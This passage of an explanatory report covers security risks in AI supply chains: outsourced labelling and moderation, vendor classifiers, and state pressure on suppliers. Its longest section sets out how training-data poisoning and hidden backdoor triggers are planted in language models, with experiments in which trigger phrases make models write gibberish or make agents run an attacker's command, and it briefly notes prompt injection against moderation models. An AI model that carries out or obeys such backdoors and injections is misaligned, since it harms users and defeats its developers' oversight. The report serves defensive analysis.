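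A cheaper compromise is to hire outside experts through a vendor but have them work on the developer's own platform. The vendor then holds the workers' records, while the tasks stay with the developer. Mercor credits this arrangement with limiting the damage to its customers. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because an intruder can't copy files from a vendor's servers if they were never stored there. The arrangement did not protect the workers, whose records Mercor still held.

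### The trouble with watching the workers

Vendors monitor their workers because a contractor paid by the hour may exaggerate her hours, paste in a chatbot's answer instead of writing her own, or let an unqualified person use her account. Monitoring also helps developers get reliable labels and know who is reading their instructions.

The objection to monitoring is that it produces more sensitive data than it protects. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs, alleges that Mercor held facial biometrics, background checks, and screenshots taken on contractors' own devices by a monitoring program called Insightful. A screenshot can show the customer's task, which the vendor was trying to protect, beside the worker's bank account or a message from her doctor. If her facial biometrics are stolen, she can't change them as she could a password.

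A program that takes a screenshot every five minutes produces 480 per worker in a forty-hour week. For 10,000 workers, that is 4.8 million a week, or about 250 million a year. Nobody will ever look at most of them, but a thief can use software to search them for passwords and account numbers.

Large companies with plenty of security staff also struggle to protect such recordings. In 2026 Meta began recording how its employees used their computers, including what they typed, to teach its models to do office work. Its chief technology officer promised to keep the data under tight control, but in June the company paused the program after discovering that any employee could have opened the recordings, which included private conversations and performance data (Landymore (2026), in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*). Although Meta was collecting them to train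 models, the recordings were as sensitive as if it had been policing its staff. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had looked at them improperly.

The objection is strongest against storing the recordings, since many checks don't need a large archive. A vendor can record only the window that contains the task and delete the images after two weeks unless someone has questioned the work. In the example above, that would leave 9.6 million screenshots on the server at any time, instead of 250 million after a year. The vendor can also check a passport once, note the result and delete the picture. Tax law still requires it to keep some details, such as a US contractor's Social Security number, but it has no similar reason to keep a video of an interview with someone it never hired.

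## What risks come with outsourced content moderation?

Outsourced content moderation lets employees of another company read users' most sensitive conversations, and it gives outsiders influence over what a safety filter blocks. The harm to moderators is well documented, but the evidence for security risks to AI companies comes mostly from comparisons with other industries.

AI developers copied the practice of outsourcing content moderation from social media companies and hired some of the same vendors. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* (Barrett, 2020) reports that social media companies outsource the vast majority of their moderation.

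### Labellers, reviewers and classifiers

Companies use "content moderation" to mean three different services. In the first, labellers tag examples of harmful text and images, and a developer trains a filter on the tagged examples. In the second, reviewers read live users' conversations that a filter has flagged and decide what to do about them. The third is a ready-made classifier, a program that scores each message for hate, violence or another kind of harm, which a company can buy instead of building its own.

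| Service | What it sees | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labellers | The developer's rules, and passages or images chosen by the developer | What the filter learns, and so what it blocks for everyone |
| Reviewers | Real users' flagged messages, sometimes with account details | What happens to one user at a time |
| Bought classifier | Every message if the vendor runs it, but nothing leaves the customer if the customer runs its own copy | Every decision at once, through a single update |

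Content moderation and data labelling can overlap. The news site Zeale reports that social media companies also use moderators' decisions on flagged posts to train automatic detectors, so one reviewer's mistake can spread to the detectors.

Reviewers see only a small share of conversations, but the ones they see are sensitive. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and its filter flags one in a thousand, reviewers read 1,000 a day. In these, people mention suicide, abuse or crimes, so they would be much more useful to a blackmailer than 1,000 conversations chosen at random.

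### OpenAI's labellers in Kenya

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, the labelling company whose workers later saw footage from Meta's glasses. OpenAI wanted to build a filter that could detect sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled the passages, and OpenAI has confirmed that their work contributed to a tool it built into ChatGPT.

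*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed parts of the workers' account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

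All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage.

The workload may also have affected the labels. A worker labelling 250 passages a shift would have just over two minutes for each. Some passages were longer than 1,000 words and would take more than four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The worker would have nearly eight minutes per passage at Sama's figure of 70 a shift.

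OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said covered all its costs. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health care. Doubling the lowest take-home wage would have added about 11% to the price, before tax. But a customer that pays more can't be sure the money will reach the workers unless the contract requires it.

In February 2022, for a separate project, Sama collected 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and hadn't opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early because of the project, though some employees said their managers blamed bad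 publicity about Sama's moderation for Facebook. By either company's account, unclear instructions to a vendor can leave both companies handling material that is illegal to possess.

### What has changed since

Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023. That May, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

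In 2023 OpenAI didn't disclose the names of its outsourcers, but its list of sub-processors now includes the companies that moderate its business customers' content.

Most of the litigation concerns Facebook's moderators, not AI labellers. In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal in Kenya, which allowed about 185 moderators to go ahead with a case seeking $1.6 billion (Musambi, 2024, *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*). That December, lawyers filed a psychiatrist's reports diagnosing more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions (Stockwell, 2024, *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*). The reports are strong evidence that many people were ill, but they can't establish how common such illness is among moderators because they cover only people who were suing.

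Thirty former moderators sued Meta and Sama in 2026 for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

Outsourcing moderation to a country can also expose a company to lawsuits there about other matters. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute are suing Meta in Kenya over hateful Facebook posts during the war in Tigray. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), the High Court disagreed because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the case began. Sama did the work there.

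Kenyan politicians have tried to change who can be sued. A clause in one bill, quoted by Tech In Africa, would make outsourcing companies liable for their employees' claims, even if another company benefited from the work. But President William Ruto said the bill would stop people from suing outsourcing companies, according to Nation. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in 2025 (Nderi (2025), in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). If the clause left workers able to sue only their direct employer, their claims might be worth little once that employer was in liquidation, as Sama is now.

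### Bribed insiders at Coinbase's vendor

The best-documented example of bribery at an outsourcing company comes from customer support, not AI moderation. Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support staff outside the United States to copy customers' records. According to Coinbase's filing with the US securities regulator, the staff already had access to this information for their jobs, so the criminals did not need to break into its systems.

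The staff may have taken data including names, addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories, according to Coinbase's letter to affected customers. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to hand over their money. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that the theft affected more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase estimated it would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

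At least two of the thieves worked for TaskUs in Indore, India. The investigation began after someone caught an employee photographing her screen with a personal device, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Coinbase data breach linked to bribed Indian support staff at TaskUs*. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data. A lawsuit alleges a much larger conspiracy that included managers, with payments of $200 a photograph and as many as 200 photographs a day (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg Law.

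TaskUs also moderates content for OpenAI in the Philippines. Nothing suggests that the thieves in Indore had access to OpenAI's data, but the reviewers in the Philippines are in a similar position to those support agents. Both groups work for a vendor and need to read private information, which they could photograph with a phone even if the computer blocks copying.

However, a support agent can often look up a particular customer and see how much money they have. A reviewer usually sees only what is in the queue, perhaps without names, so the reviewer's information is harder to sell. But a reviewer may be able to clear a flagged account. Someone using a chatbot to write malware could bribe a reviewer to let them continue, although this is speculation, not a documented case.

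### Leaks from moderation vendors

There is no well-documented case of a moderation vendor leaking flagged chatbot conversations. This is only mildly reassuring, because photographing a screen leaves no record on the computer, and vendors have little reason to publicise a theft that nobody else has noticed.

In the closest case, the chat platform Discord reported in October 2025 that an attack involving an outside customer-service company had exposed data from people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams. The data included images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to appeal against a decision about their age. Discord named the vendor as 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its systems. The case shows that an appeal can expose more personal data than the original decision, because users may have to prove who they are.

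Software faults can also put moderators at risk. In late 2016, a fault in Facebook's software revealed the profiles of more than 1,000 moderators to people whose groups they had been policing, including suspected terrorists. Vendors therefore need to protect their moderators' identities as well as the content awaiting review.

### Do bad working conditions weaken security?

Low pay probably makes bribery easier, but there is little evidence for this. TaskUs's workers in India earned between $500 and $700 a month, according to a source cited by Weiss and Roberts. Sergio Garcia, who runs a company that investigates cryptocurrency crime, told them that support agents were the weak point because they had an economic reason to accept bribes, but this is one investigator's opinion. A proper test would compare theft at vendors that do similar work for different wages.

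Higher pay alone might not have helped much. At the alleged price, one photograph was worth about a third of a month's wages, and 200 were worth $40,000, or nearly five years' wages for even the better-paid agents. Doubling salaries would still have left a strong temptation to steal. If the system had limited each agent to opening 30 accounts a day, the thief could still have earned $6,000, but 170 fewer customers would have had their data stolen.

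The arguments about turnover and distress are also inferences. A vendor that replaces 60% of its 500 reviewers in a year gives 800 people access during that year. It has to check 300 newcomers and close 300 old accounts, and will probably make some mistakes. A distressed reviewer may skim a passage she can't bear to read properly, which would make her decisions less accurate without making her dishonest.

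Fear of losing work could discourage people from reporting problems. In April 2026, less than two months after workers told Swedish newspapers about the footage from Meta's glasses, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees because Meta had ended its contract. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that they got six days' notice. Meta said Sama didn't meet its standards, while a workers' leader, Naftali Wambalo, alleged retaliation. Even if Meta's explanation is true, workers elsewhere may conclude that speaking up is dangerous and not report problems a customer needs to know about, such as a colleague photographing a screen.

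The injuries to moderators are reason enough to improve their conditions, whether or not this also prevents leaks.

### One rule, two readings

A filter learns a developer's policy from the labellers who apply it. Suppose a developer orders 10,000 labelled messages from each of two vendors and tells both to mark "any threat to hurt someone" as violent. One message in ten is a joke, such as "I'll kill you if you eat my lunch". Vendor A marks the jokes as violent because the rule covers "any threat", while Vendor B marks them as harmless because it doesn't think a joke is a threat.

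The filter therefore learns from 2,000 jokes, half of them marked violent, and gives similar jokes a score of about 0.5. The developer would block them all if it set the threshold at 0.4 and allow them all if it set it at 0.6. If Vendor A had received 70% of the order, the score would have been about 0.7, and the jokes would be blocked at either threshold. The developer's policy on jokes now depends on how the order was split between the two vendors.

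If Vendor A labelled the English messages and Vendor B the Swahili ones, the filter could learn to block a joke in one language and allow it in the other.

If two vendors interpreted the same moderation rule differently, each vendor's own quality checks would still look excellent, because its staff all read the rule the same way. The developer could find the problem by sending the same 200 messages to both vendors and reading the ones on which they disagreed. If they agreed on 180, the 90% agreement rate would sound respectable, but the other 20 messages might all be jokes, which would show that the vendors apply the rule to jokes differently.

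Real labelling rules can be hard to apply. In March 2022, a Sama labeller asked OpenAI how to label an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. If she had to guess, her guess went into the filter's training data.

Local knowledge can also affect how moderators label content. Meta treats "tugeges", a Kikuyu word, as a slur against Kikuyu people. A Kenyan government commission sees it more as a political term for blind followers, according to The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025). *Public Comment* argues that Meta has badly misread the word. A vendor in Nairobi and one in Manila might label it differently even if both were careful.

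Nobody in these examples means harm, but someone who wanted to weaken a filter could deliberately produce the same labels. Developers can reduce honest disagreements by answering labellers' questions quickly and sending each answer to every vendor.

### When a bought classifier fails or changes

A company that relies on an outside classifier has to decide whether to let all messages through unchecked or block them all when the classifier stops working. Blocking makes sense for the bank's assistant, since customers can telephone instead. But a chatbot for people in crisis might do more harm by refusing to answer than by letting messages through unchecked.

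Changes to a vendor's classifier are harder to notice than outages. Suppose a company checks 100,000 messages a day and the classifier flags 1% of them, which keeps ten reviewers busy with 100 each. If an update raises the rate to 3%, the queue grows by 2,000 messages a day, and an urgent threat may wait behind hundreds of harmless remarks. An update that flags too little is worse, because the queue shrinks and everyone may think users are behaving better.

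This kind of change has affected research. Many researchers have used Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, to compare language models. In 2023, Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the models in a well-known benchmark, and the ranking changed even though the models' answers were the same.

As with a rented model, a customer can check for changes by running the same set of labelled messages through the moderation service every day. The set should include harmless messages that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, or it won't reveal an update that blocks too much. Running a downloaded classifier avoids unannounced changes and keeps messages in-house, but the customer then has to update it as people invent new slang and new ways to evade it.

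### Replacing reviewers with models

A language model can read a policy and apply it to a flagged message, so it can do much of a reviewer's job. It can't take a bribe, and it doesn't suffer as a person does from reading about abuse. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the instructions instead of retraining hundreds of people.

If a model settled 95,000 of 100,000 flagged messages and people checked 1% of its decisions, they would read those 950 messages plus the 5,000 it couldn't settle, about 94% fewer than if they read them all. But the remaining messages might be the most upsetting, so each reviewer's work could be more distressing even though there would be far fewer reviewers.

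Using a model to moderate content adds another supplier. Its vendor may see every flagged conversation, and a fault in the model affects all of those conversations in the same way, whereas tired human reviewers make different mistakes. Users can also try prompt injection to get their messages approved. If the same developer's model runs the chatbot and checks its answers, it may miss the same problems twice.

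Models are a good way to reduce how much disturbing material people read, provided that some people still check a random sample and handle appeals. The sample has to include messages that the model cleared, because a company that checks only blocked messages won't find the harmful ones the model missed.

Workers also lose income when this work ends. When Sama cancelled its contracts with OpenAI, most of the labellers moved to other jobs and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for reading explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that they had objected because they provided for their families with this work.

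## Can a supplier plant a hidden vulnerability through data, labels or weights?

A supplier can plant a hidden vulnerability in a model by corrupting its training data, the labels people give its answers, or its finished weights, and researchers have done all three in experiments. The best-known experiment needed only 250 documents, but it planted a harmless behaviour in models far smaller than today's leading ones. There is little public evidence of real attacks on training data, and none of the known cases involves a hidden trigger in a commercial foundation model.

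### How a backdoor forms

Training adjusts a language model's weights to better predict the next word of its training text. Suppose someone adds documents in which the phrase "copper heron" always comes before praise for one insurance company. Weights that link the phrase to the praise predict these documents better, so training strengthens the link. Training doesn't distinguish a planted pattern from a useful fact, because both improve the model's predictions.

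If "copper heron" appears only in the poisoned documents, the link lasts because the other documents do little to weaken it. Training on thousands of unpoisoned documents that used the phrase in other ways would weaken the link. When the phrase is absent, the link has almost no effect, so the model does as well as a clean one on ordinary tests.

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate shares with agencies from seven other countries also describes two cruder kinds of poisoning, one that makes a model worse in general and one that biases it on a particular subject. Customers might notice either in normal use, but they may never type the trigger that activates a backdoor. A backdoor in the weights also differs from code hidden in a model file, because the hidden code attacks the computer that loads the file.

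### The access each attacker needs

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by what they can access, such as training data, preference data or finished model files. The table compares four routes an attacker could use.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web pages | The ability to post text where a crawler will find it | The developer may discard the page |
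| Purchased datasets | A job at the data vendor, or control of a source it copies | The developer may inspect the data |
| Preference labels | Work as a labeller, or control of a labelling company | Other labellers may judge the same answers |
| Published weights | Control of the model before other people download it | Somebody has to choose that model |

An attacker who posts poisoned text on the web doesn't know which pages a developer will keep or how it will train the model, and may wait a year or more to see any result. An attacker who publishes weights can check beforehand that the backdoor works and that ordinary tests miss it. *BadNets* demonstrated this with a street-sign network. But a leading developer would probably never build on a stranger's weights, although it may well collect text from a stranger's web page.

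A dataset can change after a customer has chosen it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each customer downloads the pictures or text. If the owner of an address lets it expire, whoever buys it next controls what customers download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, estimates that an attacker could often buy enough influence over such a dataset for an attack for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. The compiler of the list can prevent this cheaply by publishing a hash of each item, so that customers can discard anything that has changed.

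Insiders at a vendor could plant a vulnerability. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for an Israeli security institute, distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a state, a rival or criminals to plant something subtle. Criminals bribed Coinbase's support agents in order to copy records. A labeller could similarly be bribed to alter data, though this example is hypothetical.

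### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on poisoned pretraining data. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

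The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to vary the data while keeping the model size fixed. This gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and trained each version three times, making 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Gibberish is easy to measure during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

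The measure of success was perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is. If every token in a passage had a one-in-ten chance of coming next, its perplexity would be 10. In general it is

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability of each token. Ordinary prose scores low and random text scores very high.

Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse. The prompts without the trigger were the control, since a model that always wrote nonsense would have had high perplexity on both sets and shown little difference.

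The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

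The researchers then tested a different behaviour on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters: switching from English to German. As another control, they used a phrase similar to the trigger. This phrase rarely caused the switch, so the model had learned the trigger quite precisely. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The same was true of fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. This result may matter more to ordinary businesses, because they are far more likely to fine-tune a model than to build one and may buy the examples from a contractor.

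### Why a count is worse than a percentage

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the number of documents needed to reach that share would vary widely with the size of a model's training data.

| Training data | Documents needed if the share must be 0.1% | Documents needed if the count is constant |
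| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | About 6 million | 250, if the pattern continues |

If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the dataset, developers don't become safer as their datasets grow. A larger dataset gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents, and a reviewer more text to search. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text.

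The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and leading models are far larger. The pattern might continue in larger models, but this experiment can't establish that.

The test behaviour also limits the conclusion, because writing gibberish is simple to learn and would gain an attacker little except disruption. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

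An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably does need to poison a certain share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on increasing amounts of corrupted text and found that perplexity on clean text rose by roughly Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If C and a stayed the same, an attacker would need about ten times the poison to do the same damage to a model trained on ten times the data.

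### Harmful behaviour needs more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest successor to the 250-document experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean training to turn it into a working agent.

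The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, these rates were 10.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

The problem was worse in larger models. With the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned model scored 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so a buyer who relied on those tests would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning.

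However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the earlier experiment. Hu and colleagues also tried the attack with only 250 documents in five runs, and it failed every time. So 250 documents may be enough for other simple behaviours, as they were for gibberish, but they were far too few for this one.

It isn't clear whether the number of documents needed for harmful behaviour is also constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the 32-attempt rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each rate comes from a single run, and chance has a large effect. With the full dose of poison, three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random starting point gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%.

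### From a web page to a finished model

These experiments put poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker on the web would first have to get it there. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would reach a training dataset. They multiplied three figures:

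- 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl had a comment section.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of those pages passed a developer's quality filters.

The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which an automated campaign could attempt. The researchers inserted comments into stored copies of pages rather than posting them on real websites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators deleting spam. It also uses the filters of one openly documented dataset, and other developers' filters may be stricter. The same analysis found that text in online advertisements would hardly ever get into the data, because crawlers like Common Crawl's save a page before its advertisements load.

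Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims. A developer that rewrote all its web data might therefore block the attack in the 250-document experiment, but false claims in plain English could still remain in the training data.

They then tested how well such a lie would work. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models than from smaller ones.

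This seems to conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived clean training and was strongest in the largest model. The results most likely differ because the two teams planted different kinds of behaviour. A general preference for Boeing affects many ordinary answers, so many fine-tuning examples can help correct it. Clean fine-tuning does little to correct a rule that applies only when a trigger appears, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Neither team tested a model anywhere near the size of a leading one, so the trend with size could change.

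### Outvoting corrupt labellers

Earlier experiments, which Souly and colleagues review, found that corrupted preference labels can also plant a backdoor.

A common defence is to give each item to several workers and keep the majority's answer. Suppose a tenth of workers are corrupt and always agree on the same wrong answer, while honest workers are always right. If the developer assigns three workers to each item at random, the wrong answer wins when at least two of them are corrupt. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance of three is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the wrong answer wins on 2.8% of items. For any corrupt fraction f, that share is 3f²(1−f) + f³.

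| Corrupt workers | Wrong answers with one worker | With three | With five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well against a few corrupt workers but badly against many, and it multiplies the cost of labelling by three or five. If the count matters more than the percentage for labels too, 2.8% may be too many, since it would leave 2,800 corrupt comparisons in an order of 100,000. Corrupt workers could also keep their overall accuracy high by answering dishonestly only when they see the trigger.

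Random assignment fails if one compromised vendor supplies all three workers. Suppose a developer divides its items equally among ten vendors, one of which is entirely corrupt, and each vendor has three of its own workers vote on every item it receives. The corrupt vendor wins every vote on its tenth of the items, so 10% of the answers are wrong, the same share as if the developer had paid for one label per item instead of three.

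If the developer sends each item to three different vendors instead, the corrupt vendor has at most one vote per item and cannot outvote the other two. This requires the vendors to be independent, but two of them might pass work to the same subcontractor, or one person might have an account with both. The developer should also count the votes itself, because a vendor that reports only the result can change it. The drawback is that three companies see each item instead of one.

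### What supports the claim that poisoning already happens?

The Australian Signals Directorate says in its guidance that hostile actors are "already poisoning AI training data". It cites "joint reporting on AI data security" and unnamed research from 2025 that found several organisations had been victims.

The joint reporting is almost certainly the guide by NSA and its partners, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published. The guide describes no real attacks. It states in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning, and calls two techniques viable threats. For evidence, it cites 2023 research that estimated how cheaply someone could buy expired web addresses and how much of Wikipedia they could alter just before it published a copy of its data (up to 6.5%). This is good evidence that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

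The unnamed research may include real cases, but readers can't check how those organisations knew that someone had poisoned their data. The agencies may also have secret intelligence, so the claim could be true even though the published evidence doesn't support it.

Two of the four prominent "real-world" cases that Hershkovitz presents are research. One is the 2023 work on Wikipedia and expired addresses. The other is a 2018 experiment in which researchers corrupted the training data of a model that calculated doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The corrupted data changed the recommended dose for three quarters of the patients in the dataset, but none of them received a dose based on the model's output.

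The other two cases involve real attackers. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it racist messages, and within 16 hours it was posting Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down and blamed a coordinated attack. The attack was deliberate and succeeded, but its effect was obvious and had no hidden trigger. It was also unusually easy because Tay learned directly from strangers.

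The last case is the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation with more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz concludes that the network has poisoned the training data of chatbots such as ChatGPT. But a chatbot that repeats the network's claims may have found them through web search rather than learned them in training. A better test would be to ask the chatbot about these claims with web search switched off and compare its answers with those of a model trained before the campaign began.

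The primer also mentions another demonstration, PoisonGPT. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's.

Some artists deliberately poison training data by altering their pictures with a tool called Nightshade, so that image generators trained on the pictures without permission will learn the wrong things. Nobody has publicly shown that this has damaged a commercial model.

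Plexal and GCSCC also list five notable attacks on the layers of the AI supply chain. The attacks involved malware, tampered software and a leaked model. None involved poisoned data or backdoored weights.

A successful backdoor would be hard to discover, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none. But criminals also have little reason to plant one at present. The attackers who tampered with LiteLLM could collect passwords within hours, whereas a poisoned web page might take a year to affect a model and might never work. Poisoning suits a patient attacker, such as an intelligence agency, that wants access to a particular target.

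### Accidents that look like attacks

Bad training data usually has an innocent cause. Tired workers mislabel pictures, websites copy each other's mistakes, and two vendors can interpret the same rule differently. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance lists low-quality and biased data separately from poisoning because they involve no attacker.

A model can react strangely to a particular phrase even when nobody has planted the reaction. In early 2023, researchers found that certain strings, including the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp", made some of OpenAI's models give bizarre or evasive answers. These strings had their own entries in the models' vocabulary but probably hardly appeared in the training text, so the models had never learned how to process them.

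The NSA suggests that a sudden change in a model's behaviour is more likely to mean an attack, while a slow decline more likely means that the training data is out of date. This is a reasonable first guess for a system that keeps learning, but it doesn't help with backdoors, because a backdoor planted before release causes no change that a customer could see. A vendor's careless update can also cause a sudden change.

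Evidence of intent has to come from the bad data itself and from records of who supplied it. Random mistakes vary, so if 300 documents from unrelated websites all link the same unusual phrase to the same command, somebody probably wrote them for that purpose. Whether the bad data was deliberate or accidental, the developer first has to remove it and retrain or repair the model. A careless vendor may then only need better checks, but if the vendor was hostile, the developer has to suspect everything else it delivered.

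## When does a supplier's country become a security risk?

A supplier's country becomes a security risk when a government can force the supplier to hand over data, alter a product or stop delivering. The customer's own government can also ban a supplier, as the US Defense Department did in March 2026 when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Governments have done all of these things to technology companies, but nobody has publicly shown that a government secretly altered a commercial AI model or took data from a labelling or moderation company.

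### What would prove it

| What a government does | What would show that it happened | A clear public case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a company or worker hand over data | A warrant, an internal document or a record of the transfer | Documents leaked in 2013 showed the US National Security Agency collecting users' communications from Microsoft, Google and others |
| Has a product altered | The altered product, and evidence of who ordered the change | US and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and sold weakened encryption machines through it |
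| Cuts off supply | The order, or customers losing access | Customers lost two Anthropic models in June 2026 after a US export-control directive |
| Bans a supplier at home | A published order | The designation of Anthropic |

Bans and cut-offs are easy to confirm because people have to know about them to obey, but secret demands and alterations are much harder to confirm. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970, and journalists published the proof in 2020. By then the company had sold machines to more than 100 governments, and Switzerland's neutrality was part of its appeal.

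All four cases involve the US government, partly because American leakers, journalists and courts expose a lot of what it does. China has few equivalents, so the shortage of proven Chinese cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Demands for data

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese company would have little chance of defeating a demand under this law in court, and it probably couldn't warn its customers.

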